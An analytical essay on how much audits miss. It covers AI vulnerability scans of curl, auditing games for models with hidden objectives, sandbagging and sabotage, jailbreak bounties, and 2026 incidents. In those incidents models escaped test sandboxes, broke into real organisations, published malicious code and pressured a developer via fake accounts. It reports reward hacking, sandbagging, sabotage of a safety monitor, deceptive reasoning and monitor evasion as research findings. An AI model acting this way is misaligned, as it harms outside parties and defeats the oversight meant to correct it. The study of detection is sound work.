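In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, expected a long list of vulnerabilities, but the report claimed only five "confirmed" ones (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The curl security team spent hours checking them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned and one was an ordinary bug.

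Curl was an unusually hard target. Its developers had used fuzzers and static analysis for years, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for at least a dozen or so vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools and called the hype "primarily marketing", but he expected people to find more flaws in curl.

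Curl 8.20.0 came out on 29 April, a week before Stenberg received the report. By the summer, curl's developers had published 18 vulnerabilities in that release, and by mid-November curl's vulnerability table listed 46. The scan covered a development version from around the same time, so it probably found only about 2% of the flaws now known to have been there.

One of the flaws it missed was serious. In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a memory error in curl's code for HTTP/2, a protocol for transferring web data. Tong found it with OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service that searches open-source projects. Stenberg, in *Tag Archives*, describes it as one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, although an attack would probably just crash the program. OSV's *CURL CVE 2026 10536*, an entry in a vulnerability database, credits Joshua Rogers of AISLE with finding another memory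 error involving HTTP/2 that was also in curl 8.20.0.

The May report listed HTTP/2 among the areas it covered and reported "zero memory-safety vulnerabilities". Listing an area as covered may mean only that the auditor looked there.

The method may partly explain the poor result. In the curl scan, copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session rechecked each suspected flaw by reading the source code. In Anthropic's own searches, the model also ran the program to test its ideas, and the OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs. The 2% comes from one scan with one set-up, and a longer search with the same model might have found many more of the 46.

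### An upper limit on curl's earlier coverage

Curl publishes enough data to estimate a detection rate from later reports, as developers do with customers' defect reports. Its numbered list of past vulnerabilities shows that the project had published 170 by the end of 2025. Curl's page for version 8.17.0, released in November 2025, lists 61 vulnerabilities published since then that were already in that version. Earlier searches therefore found 170 of the 231 known flaws, or 74%. This is again an upper limit, because some old flaws may still be undiscovered.

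| Severity | Published by the end of 2025 | Published later, but present in 8.17.0 | Upper limit on earlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 42 | 1 | 98% |
| Medium | 79 | 15 | 84% |
| Low | 49 | 45 | 52% |
| All | 170 | 61 | 74% |

These limits cover every search of curl since its first published vulnerability in 2000, so a single audit's detection rate would be much lower. The searchers also had time to find nearly all of the 61 flaws, because only two were new in 8.17.0. Three of the medium-severity flaws dated back to version 7.10.6, from around 2003.

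The pattern by severity is reassuring, because the earlier searches missed far fewer of the serious flaws now known. But the project's grading changed in 2026, when the developers began treating some of the least likely problems as ordinary bugs rather than low-severity vulnerabilities. Under the older standard, the limit for low-severity flaws would be below 52%.

The overall limit also dropped from 90% to 74% in six months. When Stenberg wrote about the scan in May, only 18 of the 61 later flaws had been published. The true figure is 58% if the searches since 2025 have found half of the flaws that remained, and 41% if they have found a quarter.

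Searching only for memory errors would miss most of curl's vulnerabilities. According to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of them. Many of the others involve curl sending a password to the wrong server or reusing a connection it shouldn't. These don't normally crash the program, so AddressSanitizer wouldn't detect them.

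### A better model or a bigger search?

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI looked at vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, including companies that had used Mythos Preview. It reported that high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Epoch AI nevertheless considers it unclear how much better the model is at finding flaws for a given amount of money. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations could afford to search far more than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

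Epoch AI also cites the curl scan as a sign that earlier AI tools had found everything that Mythos Preview could find there. The later discoveries make this less convincing, because the scan missed at least 45 flaws and nobody has shown that the same model would have missed them in a more thorough search.

In Anthropic's own tests, Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, so each model had the same number of attempts. Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. A crash isn't necessarily a serious vulnerability, and one attempt with the newer model may cost more. Still, the results suggest that Mythos Preview was better at finding faults and that the surge wasn't due to spending alone.

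The minimum number of missed flaws is the same under either explanation, because the flaws were in the code either way. But the explanations differ on whether longer searches would have helped. If older models could have found most of these flaws, earlier auditors could have caught them by searching for longer, but if only a new model could find them, another year of the same audits would have changed little.

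### False alarms and unchecked reports

Anthropic said in April that it had found thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by then and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if the rest were similar, there would be more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had sent its contractors the bugs that looked most serious, so the 198 may not have been typical.

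Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that the figure didn't show how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, they compared Anthropic's examples to a "highlight reel". They also said the model probably does best on widely used software like the code it was trained on. Such searches might therefore help much less with medical devices and industrial control systems, so the results from Firefox and OpenBSD are a poor guide to what they would find there.

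Early users were more positive about false alarms. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, told reporters that the model helped experienced staff reduce them, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But such comments don't include a false alarm rate, and they come from people who had chosen to work with the model.

Curl's later experience shows that a scanner's false alarm rate depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. In November, OSS Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg explains that the developers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last report was wrong enough that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So only 11% of the reports identified a vulnerability, but 91% identified something that needed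 fixing. Counting all 45 as missed vulnerabilities would have overstated the number ninefold.

### How much the missed flaws matter

Even a confirmed flaw may be of little use to an attacker. Mozilla usually rates severity by the type of crash, without trying to build an attack. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker generally has to combine several flaws to take over a user's computer. Stenberg says that AI tools tend to report problems no user has ever run into, often involving combinations of settings that nobody would use.

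AI may also help attackers exploit more of these flaws. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Epoch AI found much clearer evidence that Mythos Preview had improved at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. A flaw that nobody bothered to exploit in 2025 could therefore become more dangerous even if the code stays the same.

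Finding a flaw protects users only once developers fix it. When Anthropic published its results in April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but curl relies on a small team. That team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover from the workload.

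## Auditing games with hidden objectives

The organisers of an auditing game know what there is to find, whereas nobody knows how many flaws the AI searches of Firefox and curl missed. Results since 2025 range from identifying every altered model to finding nothing. Auditors did best when the organisers had not tried to hide the behaviour, and how the organisers trained the model could matter as much as the auditors' tools. Most games involved only a few models, and some included no benign ones, so those games can't show how often auditors raise false alarms.

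### A model trained to please its graders

In Anthropic's first game, the model's hidden objective was to score well with reward models, including by exploiting their errors. The researchers invented 52 such errors, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and repeats it in a simplified form on a freely available model. The researchers first trained the original model on made-up documents to teach it about the errors. They then trained it to give answers that exploited the errors, and finally trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

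In the replication, the researchers left five errors out of the second stage, and the model learned to exploit those too. This suggests it had picked up a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated Anthropic's model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed despite extensive efforts. Building the model had taken months, but Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, described such audits as taking a few days.

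Auditors with access to the training data had a strong clue, because the made-up documents described the errors outright. Another clue came from sparse autoencoders, interpretability tools that split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Some features were active when the model pursued its objective, even in answers to innocent questions.

The researchers also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. They had trained it to keep the objective secret only when it spoke as the assistant, but in the user's role it gave the objective away in only 1.2% of attempts. A related technique, in which the model continued a description of an assistant behaving oddly, worked in 11.4% of attempts. In Sheshadri and colleagues' replication, both rates dropped to nearly zero after the training against disclosure. They did find an internal feature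 that was active when the model exploited errors, but they didn't run a game to test whether auditors would have understood it.

### AI agents in the same game

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids this problem by giving the task to an AI agent that starts afresh on every run. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and often got stuck on its first idea.

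When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. By the earlier formula for independent reviewers, just four agents with a 13% chance each would have a 43% chance that at least one succeeded. Anthropic presumably ran more than four, so probably either the agents made the same mistakes or some correct answers were discarded when their findings were combined.

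Searching the training data and using the interpretability tools were both key to winning, which fits the result of the human game. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Anthropic tested two other agents on different tasks. One held hundreds of conversations with each model and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the transcripts. The other had a much easier job, because it was given a description of the behaviour it had to build a test for. Its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

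### Telling altered models from benign ones

The first game included no benign models, so a team that always reported a hidden objective would have been right that there was one. Two later games included both altered and benign models and produced nearly opposite results.

One game was about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by underperforming on tests. A developer might then release a dangerous model, believing it was harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that they had the ability, these two had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. The three benign models could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, but had to perform nearly as well as the models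 they came from.

A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell the sandbagging models from the benign ones. They could read test transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. They then got another 80 person-hours with training allowed. To win, they had to assign at least 90% confidence to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each benign model, and give evidence that a referee could follow.

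The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Someone who called all five benign without examining them would have got three right.

*Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an informal commentary by Taylor, Black and colleagues, gives more detail on the mistakes. In the first phase, the team was more than 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. It gave one of the real sandbaggers only a 25% chance of sandbagging and called it "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, the team caught this sandbagger and cleared one benign model, but missed the other sandbagger, which it had identified in the first phase. Its detection rate was therefore 50% in both phases.

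Reading transcripts and varying the prompts helped very little. Probes, which are simple classifiers for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to a benign model's double negatives. The most effective method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question and see whether its score jumped. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes also improved benign models, so a jump didn't prove sandbagging.

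The team also ran out of time to apply this training method to all of the tests. A later analysis showed that it would have caused a large jump in the performance of the sandbagger the team missed in the second phase.

Some of the false alarms may result from the game's rules. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a password-locked model is not very different from a benign model that hasn't had enough practice at a task, since both improve under the right conditions. A developer who only wants accurate test results could train every model this way and never find out which ones had been sandbagging. But this requires access to training, which outside testers don't always get, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*.

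In the other game, auditors got everything right. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. The saboteurs deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers. One was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and stopped the crashes by making the monitor search for nothing.

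The researchers first used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model puts another through invented scenarios and a third grades the results. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman then had two hours to classify the models as saboteurs or benign, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

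The automated audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs without Bowman. Petri had elicited clear sabotage from all three, and its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged it. But its overall reports on two of the saboteurs omitted this evidence. Those two models' average scores didn't stand out either, because the benign models also misbehaved more than publicly released Claude models do. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

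The sandbagging team worked for 240 person-hours on five models, 120 times as long as Bowman, and did far worse. Bowman had an automated search to help him, but it probably mattered more that Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide. They expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. Their game is comparable to the easy bug in the Pvote review, because success shows that the auditors meet a minimum standard and failure would have been alarming.

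### How the training method affects detection

AuditBench is better suited to comparing methods, because it has 56 models instead of five. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and trained each into four models. They trained two of the four on documents describing the behaviour and the other two on example conversations displaying it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. Because the four models share the same behaviour, any difference between them must come from the training.

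The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. The table shows how often one of its ten guesses was right, averaged over all 56 models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Target continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
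| Auditor writes the start of the target's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The training method affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On this hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

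The gap is even larger for the best tool, which succeeded 58% of the time overall but 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups trained on documents. This implies an average of only about 31% on the other two. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a tool that makes the target continue raw text suits a model trained on raw documents. An experimenter who had used only document training would have concluded that the agent finds more than four fifths of hidden behaviours.

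Success also depended on the hidden behaviour. Flattery showed up in ordinary conversation, so the agent usually spotted it by chatting. Deference to users who were wrong tended to emerge only in longer conversations, and the agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs by chatting and in 41 with Petri's transcripts. But when a model withheld information from users who might harm animals, the agent identified this in 60 runs by chatting and in 37 with Petri's transcripts. Petri scored slightly worse overall but found things that ordinary chat missed, much as different software testing methods found different vulnerabilities.

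### Why looking inside the models helped so little

White-box tools gave mixed results in AuditBench, though Anthropic's first game might have led one to expect them to do best. The five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the weaker training against confession. On the models with the stronger training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

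The tools sometimes found useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One group of models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent would have had to guess the particular form of cheating before it could check for it.

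Misleading evidence also distracted agents. When researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents also neglected some tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue raw text, it never did. A helper model that automatically wrote many prompts fixed this, which explains much of the gap between the top and middle rows of the table.

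White-box tools helped with some behaviours. When models had been arguing against AI regulation, the chatting agent detected this in one of 16 runs, and in eight of 16 when it had a sparse autoencoder. But two of the black-box tools with a helper model succeeded in 15 of 16.

These results conflict with the first game less than they seem to, because the three winning teams had training data as well as weights, while the AuditBench agent had no tool for searching the training data. The data may have helped those teams more than the weights did.

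A newer white-box tool has done somewhat better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe behaviours it has learned. They developed it on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to unfamiliar models. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool and 53% with the next-best tool they tested. AuditBench's own figure for its best tool is 58%, so the improvement may be very small.

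They also tried the tool on the replication of Anthropic's first model. It got the model to report 16 of the 52 errors it exploited, up from two, but the model never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. An auditor would still have had to infer that objective from the reported errors.

### What auditors know in advance

People who make bolder guesses about a model usually already suspect something. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how much prior knowledge helps auditors. They trained models of three sizes to favour one politician by encouraging users to take extreme actions, but only in narrow circumstances. The auditors' prompts reflected different amounts of knowledge, from only the fact that models can have hidden objectives to full details of the loyalty.

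Five scripted black-box techniques failed to expose the loyalty to a politician in any of 3,150 answers from seven models. The prompts in those tests reflected only a general suspicion, or at most knowledge of the circumstances that triggered the loyalty. When the auditors knew which politician to ask about, the best technique worked in 17% of answers from one model, and most did worse. The scripts contained only ten prompts for each technique, so a more inventive auditor might have succeeded. But Petri, which adapts its questions as it goes, also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without the politician's name.

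Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated training examples for concerning content found many of the harmful ones, even when they made up a small share of the data. It became less accurate as they got rarer. This again suggests that access to data may matter more than access to weights.

Reading the training data might not reveal the problem, however. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that had been trained, with methods developed by others, to answer harmful requests in a secret code. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted. With the introspection adapter attached, the researchers identified the change in behaviour in at least one of five attempts for seven of the nine models, but the models never mentioned the code itself.

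An automated auditor's results can also change with its instructions, so two people using the same tool could reach different conclusions about the same model. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to score, from 1 to 10, how readily models cheat on impossible programming tasks. Giving the auditor examples of the target's past behaviour raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 in one case, and just describing a related test also raised scores. In another case, giving it a real program to base its scenarios on lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Slater and colleagues hadn't planted the behaviour, so nobody can say which score was closest to the truth.

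### More auditors on the same case

A game published in November 2026 had far more auditors than the others, though they were looking for sabotaged research rather than a hidden objective. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher stood in for an untrustworthy AI. The researcher carried out ten experiments honestly, then repeated them with deliberate flaws meant to change the conclusions, producing ten honest records and twelve sabotaged ones.

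Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each. They had the full records and help from AI models, and could run their own experiments. They knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged record and one of an honest record, the auditor of the sabotaged record was more suspicious only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

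At one reasonable cut-off, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones. At those rates, a clean verdict lowers the chance of sabotage only from 50% to 42%. A cut-off that flagged more records would have caught 82% of the sabotaged ones, but also flagged 73% of the honest ones.

A single audit fully identified 17% of the deliberate flaws it could have found. With four or five auditors on each sabotaged record, the formula for independent reviewers predicts that 53% to 62% of the flaws would be fully identified by at least one auditor. The actual figure was 42%, and no auditor even partly identified another 48%. As with code reviewers, some flaws were hard for everyone to find. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw, and all five missed two other serious ones.

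The strongest AI models may already be better than people at identifying these flaws. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of them without being able to run experiments, although Shenoy and colleagues couldn't rule out that its lead was due to chance. AuditBench's agent ran on a much weaker model, so an agent built on one of the best current models would probably succeed more often.

### Detection rates and false alarms together

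| Game | Auditors and access | Effort | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing reward models, 2025 | Three teams with weights and training data | A few days | 3 of 3 teams | No benign models |
| | One team, queries only | A few days | 0 of 1 team | No benign models |
| Same objective, AI auditors, 2025 | One agent, with internals and training data | One run | 13% of runs | No benign models |
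| | Many agents combined | Parallel runs | 42% | No benign models |
| Ten behaviours, 2025 | AI agent, with a person reviewing | Hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 | – |
| Sandbagging, first phase, 2025 | Team with queries and internals | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, second phase, 2025 | Same team, could also train the models | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Overt saboteurs, 2026 | One person with Petri's results | Two hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
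| | Petri's reports and scores alone | About 2,100 transcripts | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| AuditBench, 2026 | AI agent, chat only | 16 runs per model | 36% of runs | No benign models |
| | AI agent with the best published tool | 16 runs per model | 58–59% of runs | No benign models |
| Secret loyalty, 2026 | Scripted queries, politician unknown | 30 answers per technique and model | 0% of answers | 0% |
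| | Scripted queries, politician known | 30 answers per technique and model | 0–17% of answers | 0% |
| Sabotaged research, 2026 | People with full records and AI help | 90 minutes | 51% of audits | 31% |

The percentages in the "Found" column don't all measure the same thing. In AuditBench, the agent had to identify the behaviour but got ten guesses. In the sandbagging and saboteur games, the auditors only had to say which models had been altered. In the research game, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records but explained what was wrong in a much smaller share of the audits.

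The false alarm column is empty for the games that people would most like to generalise from, because auditors in those games were looking for a specific hidden objective or behaviour. False alarms are still a danger in such searches. The instructions for an AI auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warn that a model with no planted behaviour will invent a "goal" when given certain prompts. These invented goals tend to be vague and to change between answers, so asking several times gives an auditor some protection.

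Self-reports can also falsely suggest sandbagging. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to the two models from the sandbagging game, 33% of the answers described something like sandbagging. So did 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. The difference is useful over many answers, but any single answer is weak evidence.

Knowing exactly what to look for can make false alarms more likely. When Petri had the politician's name and the circumstances, it drew out loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of its audits of the smallest model that Lamerton and Roger trained, and in 70% of its audits of the same model before they trained it, when it had no secret loyalty.

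### What three successes out of four can show

Counting all four teams, auditors found the objective in Anthropic's first game 75% of the time. With so few teams, very different true rates could have produced that result. The exact 95% interval runs from the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which three or fewer would. Its limits solve

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025 and 1 − p⁴ = 0.025

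which gives about 19% and 99%. So the result fits auditors who usually fail as well as auditors who almost never do.

The comparison between teams with and without access is even weaker evidence on its own. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The case for access is supported more by the agents' reliance on data search and by the secret loyalty experiment, where checking the training data worked and black-box questioning mostly failed.

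The same arithmetic applies to the two games with benign models. Catching three out of three saboteurs gives an interval for the detection rate of 29% to 100%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 84%. Taken literally, the first phase of the sandbagging game implies that a flagged model was less likely to be a sandbagger than an unflagged one. That mostly shows how little one can conclude from five models, and Taylor and colleagues say that their game offers no quantitative guarantees.

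More teams would narrow the interval for Anthropic's model but would not show how often teams detect other objectives. Suppose that half of all hidden objectives are so easy that every team finds them and the other half are so hard that no team does. If a hundred teams investigated one easy objective, all would succeed and the interval would run from 96% to 100%, although the average detection rate across objectives is 50%.

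AuditBench has this problem in a milder form. Each tool's success rate comes from 896 runs, which would give a margin of error of about three percentage points if the runs were independent. But the runs cover only 14 behaviours, and the agent found some of these nearly always and others hardly ever. If success rates varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the margin would be about 17 points, and more runs on the same behaviours would not reduce it. All the main results also come from one underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B.

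Auditors would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 90% of hidden objectives, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Each of the 29 models would need a different objective, and the test would also have to include benign models to catch an auditor who flags everything.

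## Red-teaming, AI bug bounties and behaviour discovered after release

Developers who test a new model before release don't know what there is to find, unlike the organisers of an auditing game. Like Mozilla and the curl project, they can count only what people find, though later searches give some idea of what earlier ones missed. In the best-documented case, which involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, about a dozen tests in the right situation would probably have revealed more than thousands of extra tests of the usual kind.

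### A bounty with no winners

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusal, and a universal jailbreak works on a whole list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that filters users' inputs and the model's answers. Outsiders tried to break it on two occasions.

The first test was a two-month bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. There were ten forbidden questions and a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. In February 2025, Anthropic put an updated version online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a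 universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

If the demonstration had ended after five days, neither search would have found a universal jailbreak. The bounty tested a prototype that differed from the system in the demonstration, so its participants didn't necessarily miss the jailbreak that was found later. The prototype refused too many harmless questions, which may have made it harder to break.

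Even so, the bounty's empty result was weaker evidence than 3,000 hours of failure might suggest. Suppose people find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average. The chance that a 3,000-hour search finds none is

e^(−3000/3700) ≈ 44%

The bounty could therefore easily have found nothing even if the prototype was no stronger than the updated version. The bounty's result alone is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

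This calculation treats all hours as equally productive, but in software bounties newcomers helped more than extra time did. The demonstration had nearly twice as many participants as the bounty, and they spent an average of about 11 hours each, compared with 16 in the bounty. Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted more skilled people. With only one universal jailbreak, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

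### What counts as a success

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set a universal jailbreak as the bounty's goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal gaps in the defence. The number of successes in the demonstration depends heavily on what counts as success. All 339 participants passed the first question, four passed the last, and one had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic presumably counted only people who had passed the first question, so the number who tried it and failed is unknown.

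In an automated test of the updated version, 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters. About 440 attempts therefore got through, even though hundreds of people took nearly a week to break the defence completely.

Neither exercise allows a capture-recapture estimate. Anthropic lists the most successful kinds of strategy but doesn't report how many participants found each one. Without knowing how much the participants' findings overlapped, nobody can tell whether the four who passed all the questions had found most of the strategies that work or only a small share of them.

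The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Every system it tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If red-teamers always succeed, their success rate can't show which defences are stronger, but the time they take can. The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and a later one, from minutes to several hours. These figures measure the effort needed to find the first jailbreak and don't indicate how many others remain.

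### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

In 2026, developers also discovered that models had taken harmful actions nobody had asked for, sometimes months earlier.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched its own records.

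Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of tests that measure how well a model can hack, and found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment so that they did.

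The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic found all three within about a day of starting its review. The evidence was already in its records, and Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed those records more thoroughly.

In September, Anthropic reported that this review had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group, and found a fourth incident, from January.

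Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging but compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%. The first scan also discarded 98% of the transcripts, so Claude would not have seen an incident that left none of the expected signs.

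Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate search of the company's own test environments, in which automated monitors found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. Models exploited several misconfigurations but did not compromise any outside system.

AISI had meanwhile seen similar behaviour in its own capture-the-flag tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the test and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

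OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all found this behaviour in tests of hacking ability, not in tests designed to catch misaligned models. The hacking tests gave models a difficult task and many hours to work on it. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

### Finding an incident and misjudging it

In its first report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, but it had changed this assessment by September.

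In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic restarted the run from various points with altered evidence. When it added clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this as "biased reasoning", meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue the task. The first reviewers had found the incident but accepted the model's explanation of it, much as some of the Rice students noticed a change in the voting program without working out what it did.

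The same explanation would also have got past an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only what it had done and seen, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor would have caught the other two incidents that Anthropic had studied closely, though one of them probably only because the model had written about the harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests before release indicate a weakening of several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems.

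### Had earlier tests already shown the behaviour?

Behaviour that becomes public after a model's release may already appear in its system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with the model. Anthropic says earlier cards had described milder forms of the behaviour in its four incidents. In one business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 justified price fixing after calling it unethical. But Anthropic says its pre-release audit "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

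Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access.

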